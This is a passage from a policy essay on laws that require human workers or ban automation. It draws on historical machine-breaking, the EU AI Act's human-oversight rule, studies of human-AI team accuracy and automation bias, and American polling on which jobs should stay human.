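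Prices alone don't explain why gig mills ran in Gloucestershire for decades before clothiers could safely use them in Wiltshire. The two counties are neighbours and had similar wages and the same cloth trade. The main difference was that Wiltshire's shearmen were better organised. Mokyr and Frey are therefore more convincing on why a particular ban passed or failed, though Allen's argument about prices does more to explain why anyone wanted the machine.

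### Threshing machines and the cost of unrest

The rulers Frey describes feared riots, and one well-measured episode suggests they had reason to. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) studies the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830 to 1832, when English farm workers burned barns, attacked officials and broke threshing machines in more than 3,000 incidents. Threshing by hand, which meant beating grain from the husk, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker five times as productive, and a water-powered one ten times.

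The economists searched 118,758 newspaper issues for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added official farm surveys and mapped the results by parish. Winter unemployment was 7.6 percent where the machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere, with no difference in summer. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a machine and 13.6 percent of those without.

Farmers may have avoided threshing machines where they expected unrest, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and about half as many riots. Before 1830, soil type made no difference to unrest.

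The evidence is convincing that threshing machines led to more riots, but it doesn't establish how many more. In the simple comparison, each machine is associated with about 0.35 more riots, while the soil method gives 6.4 to 6.6. The data contain about 600 machines and 2,980 riots, so the first figure would account for about 7 percent of the riots and the second for more riots than took place. The gap arises partly because the machine count comes from newspaper advertisements, which missed most machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had advertised one.

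Unlike the bookkeeping example, this also harms people who neither buy the product nor lose the job. A ban was not necessarily the best way to prevent that harm. In the half of parishes nearer to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong, presumably because workers could leave for other jobs. The link was stronger where landowners had already enclosed the common land on which labourers kept a cow or a few sheep. These comparisons, which Caprettini and Voth call suggestive, support the same remedy as the economic models, which is to give workers better alternatives to their current jobs.

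The rioters got something close to a ban for a while. Some local magistrates advised farmers to put their machines away, until the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, told the magistrates that the machines deserved the law's protection. Courts passed 252 death sentences, of which 19 were carried out. Yet Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale for years. An earlier working paper by Caprettini and Voth, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the riot areas. That finding needs some caution because the published article doesn't repeat it.

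### Where a ban could hold

The bans that lasted in practice mostly covered goods and services that customers could not buy elsewhere. Road journeys can't be imported, so England's rule that a man walk in front of a road engine lasted 31 years. American full-crew laws were similarly protected from competition, since a railroad can't move its track to another state. Ribbons, however, are light and valuable enough to ship easily, so the German towns that banned the ribbon loom had to compete with Basel's ribbons. The German cigar law held while currency controls and then war kept out most foreign cigars, but the industry it protected failed soon after European competition returned.

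Bans also worked better when workers enforced them. Wiltshire's shearmen and the ribbon guilds knew at once who had installed a machine and could refuse to work there, whereas the 1552 act depended on somebody going to court. India's bank unions had the same advantage in the 1980s, and American dockworkers have it now. A law can't easily give workers this advantage if they aren't organised.

Even a well-enforced ban doesn't stop people from switching to a substitute. The cigar law kept machines out of cigar making, but smokers could still buy machine-made cigarettes. Nevada's ban on therapy apps similarly leaves general chatbots alone. Bookkeeping and phone support can be supplied from elsewhere even more easily than ribbon. Truck driving and nursing have to be done on the spot, so a legislature that wants to keep people in those jobs has a much better chance of succeeding, but its own residents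 are also more likely to bear the cost.

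## Experiments and surveys on what a required human adds

A legislature can probably keep people in truck cabs and hospitals, but its residents will pay for them and may ask what they get for the money. Supporters usually answer that a person prevents mistakes, or that the public would rather deal with people. Researchers test the claim about mistakes by giving the same task to people, to software and to the two together. They mostly have to rely on surveys to test the claim about what the public prefers.

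### The EU's human-oversight rule

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known human-oversight rule. It requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the full text of the article.

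The EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026). Bauer adds that Article 14 requires somebody to be able to override the system, but not to be present. One trained person could therefore oversee software that makes thousands of decisions a day, so the article protects hardly any jobs. It sets a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border control.

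It is hard for a regulator to tell whether an overseer does any good. Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check. An inspector can use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a company could pass with an overseer who never catches anything. The inspector can instead run an experiment to measure what share of faulty outputs the overseers detect. Measuring that share to within ten percentage points takes about 100 faulty outputs. If the software errs once in 100 cases and the overseer sees 100 cases a day, collecting them takes 100 working days, unless the inspector plants some.

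### When the person makes the machine worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary). That gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations.

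The two results apply to different laws. A sectoral ban that keeps professionals from using AI prevents the gain of 0.64 standard deviations. A human-presence rule adds a person to software that a company would otherwise run alone, so its effect depends on whether the person or the software is better at the task. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

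In one set of experiments in the analysis, Cabrera and colleagues used the same design for different tasks and found both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's.

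Results also depended on the kind of task. Human-AI combinations showed losses on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of answers, and a gain of 0.19 standard deviations on creative tasks such as writing text or making images. That gain could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. These results give more support to the screenwriters' contract, which lets writers use AI if the studio agrees, than to a rule that a person approve every insurance claim.

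These numbers are out of date as a guide to current software, because AI has improved greatly since mid-2023 and now beats people at many more tasks. If the pattern holds, adding a person to those tasks used to improve results and now worsens them. Adding a person already worsened results in face matching. In the earlier studies reviewed in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people with AI help were never more accurate than the AI alone.

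Better software makes a human checker harder to justify. A checker adds correct answers by catching the AI's mistakes and loses them by overturning answers that were right. Suppose the checker catches 40 percent of the mistakes in 1,000 cases.

| AI's accuracy alone | Mistakes in 1,000 cases | Mistakes the checker catches | Right answers the checker can wrongly overturn before doing net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
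| 80% | 200 | 80 | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 20 of 950 (2.1%) |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 4 of 990 (0.4%) |

The table counts all mistakes equally, but some often do more harm than others. If missing a tumour does fifty times as much harm as a false alarm, a checker who prevents four missed tumours can cause up to 200 false alarms before the check does more harm than good. The case for requiring a human is therefore stronger where one type of error is far worse than the other and the person is good at catching the worse type.

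### Clinicians who agreed with a wrong answer

People who check a machine's work often fail by accepting its mistakes, a tendency called automation bias. In a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments on MRI scans with and without AI help. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with the AI, as Bauer notes.

The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2 percent without the AI to 96.4 percent with it, so their errors fell from 12.8 to 3.6 per 100 readings. Automation bias caused about 1.6 of the remaining 3.6 errors. The study is good evidence for giving clinicians the software, but much weaker evidence for relying on them to catch the software's mistakes, since the AI misled them in nearly half of the remaining errors.

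The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a harsher test by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

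The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the results measure how radiologists respond to advice, not how any real product performs. Wrong advice was also unusually common. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) went further, using scans half of which contained at least one false finding by the AI. Errors are presumably rarer in an ordinary clinic, but that may not help the checker, who has little reason to look hard at a suggestion after seeing 200 correct ones in a row.

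### What a checker needs

The most obvious thing a human reviewer needs is time. An insurance clerk who approves a claim every ten seconds legally counts as a human in the process but can do little more than click. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, make the problem worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce plans, actions and text faster than anyone can review them. Users who get one approval request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code works because it passed the automated tests. The paper reports no new experiment and bases its argument on earlier research that goes back decades.

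To give reviewers enough time for each decision, an oversight rule would have to limit each reviewer's workload, which would make it a minimum staffing rule. If a proper review takes five minutes, one person can do about 90 a day, and a company whose software makes 9,000 decisions a day would need 100 reviewers. This would protect jobs but cancel much of the company's savings from the software.

Reviewing only the doubtful cases costs less. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. The systems stated how confident they were in each answer, and the researchers used this to decide which audits should go to a clinician. Two systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To reach 76 percent, the first needed a clinician to review 39.2 percent of its cases, and the second needed 29.6 percent. So one company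 could need about a third more clinician time than another for the same accuracy. A law that set the human share at 30 percent would be just enough for the second system but too little for the first, and the share each system needs will change with the next version of the software.

Checkers also need the authority to disagree. Bauer notes that the AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to give overseers sufficient authority, and that under the European Commission's draft guidelines a company cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding a person who cannot actually overturn the output. But a checker who must justify every disagreement to a manager, and never has to justify agreeing, will soon learn to agree. California's dismissal law, SB 947, handles this better than Article 14 because it requires the reviewer to have other evidence even when agreeing with the software.

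Keeping workers skilled is harder to do by law. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, so they are least prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues list evidence of a similar loss of skill among people who use AI heavily. They recommend training, rotating staff and building deliberate pauses into the software. Airlines have a similar problem, and since 2013 the American aviation regulator has urged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow.

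If people have to do some cases unaided to stay competent, a law could reserve a share of cases for that purpose. This is probably the best argument for a minimum human share on grounds of quality. But the share might be small, nobody has established how much practice is enough, and a hospital that depends on human checkers already has a reason to keep them in practice.

People also learn to check better if they find out when they were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that participants learned the right answer after each case in only ten. When people got both this feedback and an explanation of the AI's reasoning, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone by about 0.3 standard deviations. With explanations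 but no feedback, they did worse by about the same amount. The papers differ in many other ways, none of them varied feedback experimentally, and the gain with feedback could still be chance. Many real jobs also provide no feedback. For example, a loan officer never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

The typical experiment in this set lasted one session of about 30 cases, without practice. It could not detect skills fading over five years or reviewers improving over five months, and it did not measure how many people an employer would keep. It also measured accuracy on ordinary cases, whereas the argument for keeping a driver in the truck or a conductor on the train depends on rare emergencies. The best evidence that extra staff help comes from Queensland's nurse ratios, which added people where no machine was doing the work.

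### Occupations that Americans would keep human

The public might still want a required person even if that person added nothing to the results. In a survey published in October 2025, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults to rate a sample of 940 occupations twice, first considering AI as it was and then imagining AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. The share of occupations that the public was willing to automate rose from 30 to 58 percent, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

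Most resistance to automation in the survey was about whether the software was good enough. Friis and Riley also measured whether people thought using AI in a job was wrong regardless of its benefits. These moral objections hardly changed when the AI got better and cheaper. They applied to about 12 percent of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Cashiers were at the other extreme, because people's willingness to have AI do the work exceeded the technology's ability to do it.

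According to the abstract reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), the sample matched the census on demographic quotas and produced 23,570 ratings. That is about 25 ratings per occupation. If the ratings were yes-or-no answers, the margin of error for a single occupation would be around 20 percentage points, so the broad pattern is much more reliable than the rank of any one job.

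These preferences do not automatically justify a law, because people who want a human therapist can already choose one. A ban only stops others from choosing the software. Its supporters have to argue that AI therapy is wrong even for people who want it, which is roughly what Friis and Riley's measure of moral objection captures. Most societies ban some things on that basis, such as selling kidneys. But many people already use general chatbots for emotional support, so what Americans say about AI therapy differs from what many of them do.

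The survey supports the therapy laws more than most of the others, and it offers hardly any support for Long Beach's self-checkout ordinance, at least as a matter of public preference. It also doesn't show how much more people would pay for a human, because participants knew that the AI was cheaper but not by how much, or whether the saving would go to them.

### Polls on limiting AI to protect jobs

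National polls ask about workers in general more often than about particular jobs. The AP-NORC poll of September 2026 interviewed 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to protect the country's workers in its approach to AI, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans. About half said the same of promoting technological innovation (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

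Respondents could call every goal important, and at least 30% must have called both of these important, since 80% and 50% add up to 130%. They were not asked what they would give up for either goal, or how the government should protect workers. Someone who wants better unemployment benefits and someone who wants a ban on robot trucks would give the same answer, so legislators can't fairly quote the 80% as support for a human-share floor.

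A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,500 adults in March also found that more people wanted government policy to restrict AI than to promote it, especially among those who expected AI to reduce jobs (CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026)). Respondents were less comfortable with AI making medical diagnoses or driving their taxis than with AI proofreading. By September, most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)).

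For *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), Blue Rose Research, which tests messages for Democrats, asked 6,594 people online in March which of two goals should matter more to the government. The first was to help workers who lose jobs to AI by funding new jobs and basic benefits, even if that limited tech companies' profits. The second was to encourage companies to innovate and outcompete other countries, even if they could "profit while eliminating jobs in the US". Fifty-eight percent chose helping workers, 20 percent chose innovation and 22 percent were not sure. The wording favours the workers' side, and the first option puts the cost on tech companies, which few respondents own. Under a human-share floor, customers would pay, like the town's businesses that paid $19 instead of $10 for bookkeeping.

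The same survey asked how the government should respond to job losses from AI. Of those surveyed, 54 percent favoured creating good-paying jobs and 17 percent favoured giving people money directly. This gives some support to the idea that money cannot replace a job. But the question was about new jobs for people who had lost theirs, which is closer to public jobs or a wage subsidy than to a ban on replacing workers.

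Support can also survive counterarguments. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports a larger survey, also with Blue Rose, in which people read short arguments for and against 79 policies and then had to choose a side. Majorities still backed 61 of them. Popular ideas included retraining and compensation for displaced workers, which both help people after they lose their jobs. Policies that mentioned AI did worse, with majorities backing 31 of 48, compared with 30 of the 31 that didn't mention it. The policies differed in more than their wording, but the comparison gives no sign that naming AI makes a policy more popular.

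None of these questions told respondents how much protecting workers would add to their own bills. Support for data centres fell sharply when a price was stated. In a Politico poll covered by RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 percent supported building a data centre, but only 12 percent did if it would raise energy prices by $50 a month. Support for requiring a human worker might hold up better, since people have a moral attachment to jobs that they don't have to data centres. But it might also fall, as support for petrol attendants did in New Jersey when pollsters asked about a discount of 15 cents a gallon for self-service.

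Opinion on AI can also shift quickly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, most of whom had taken part four months earlier. Opposition to a new data centre in their own area had grown from 49 to 61 percent, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI barely moved, at 68 percent. In the later survey, 58 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on employment over the next ten years, including 57 percent of its heaviest users. Polls can't measure how many jobs AI has actually taken. In the earlier round, 29 percent said they were worried about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI.
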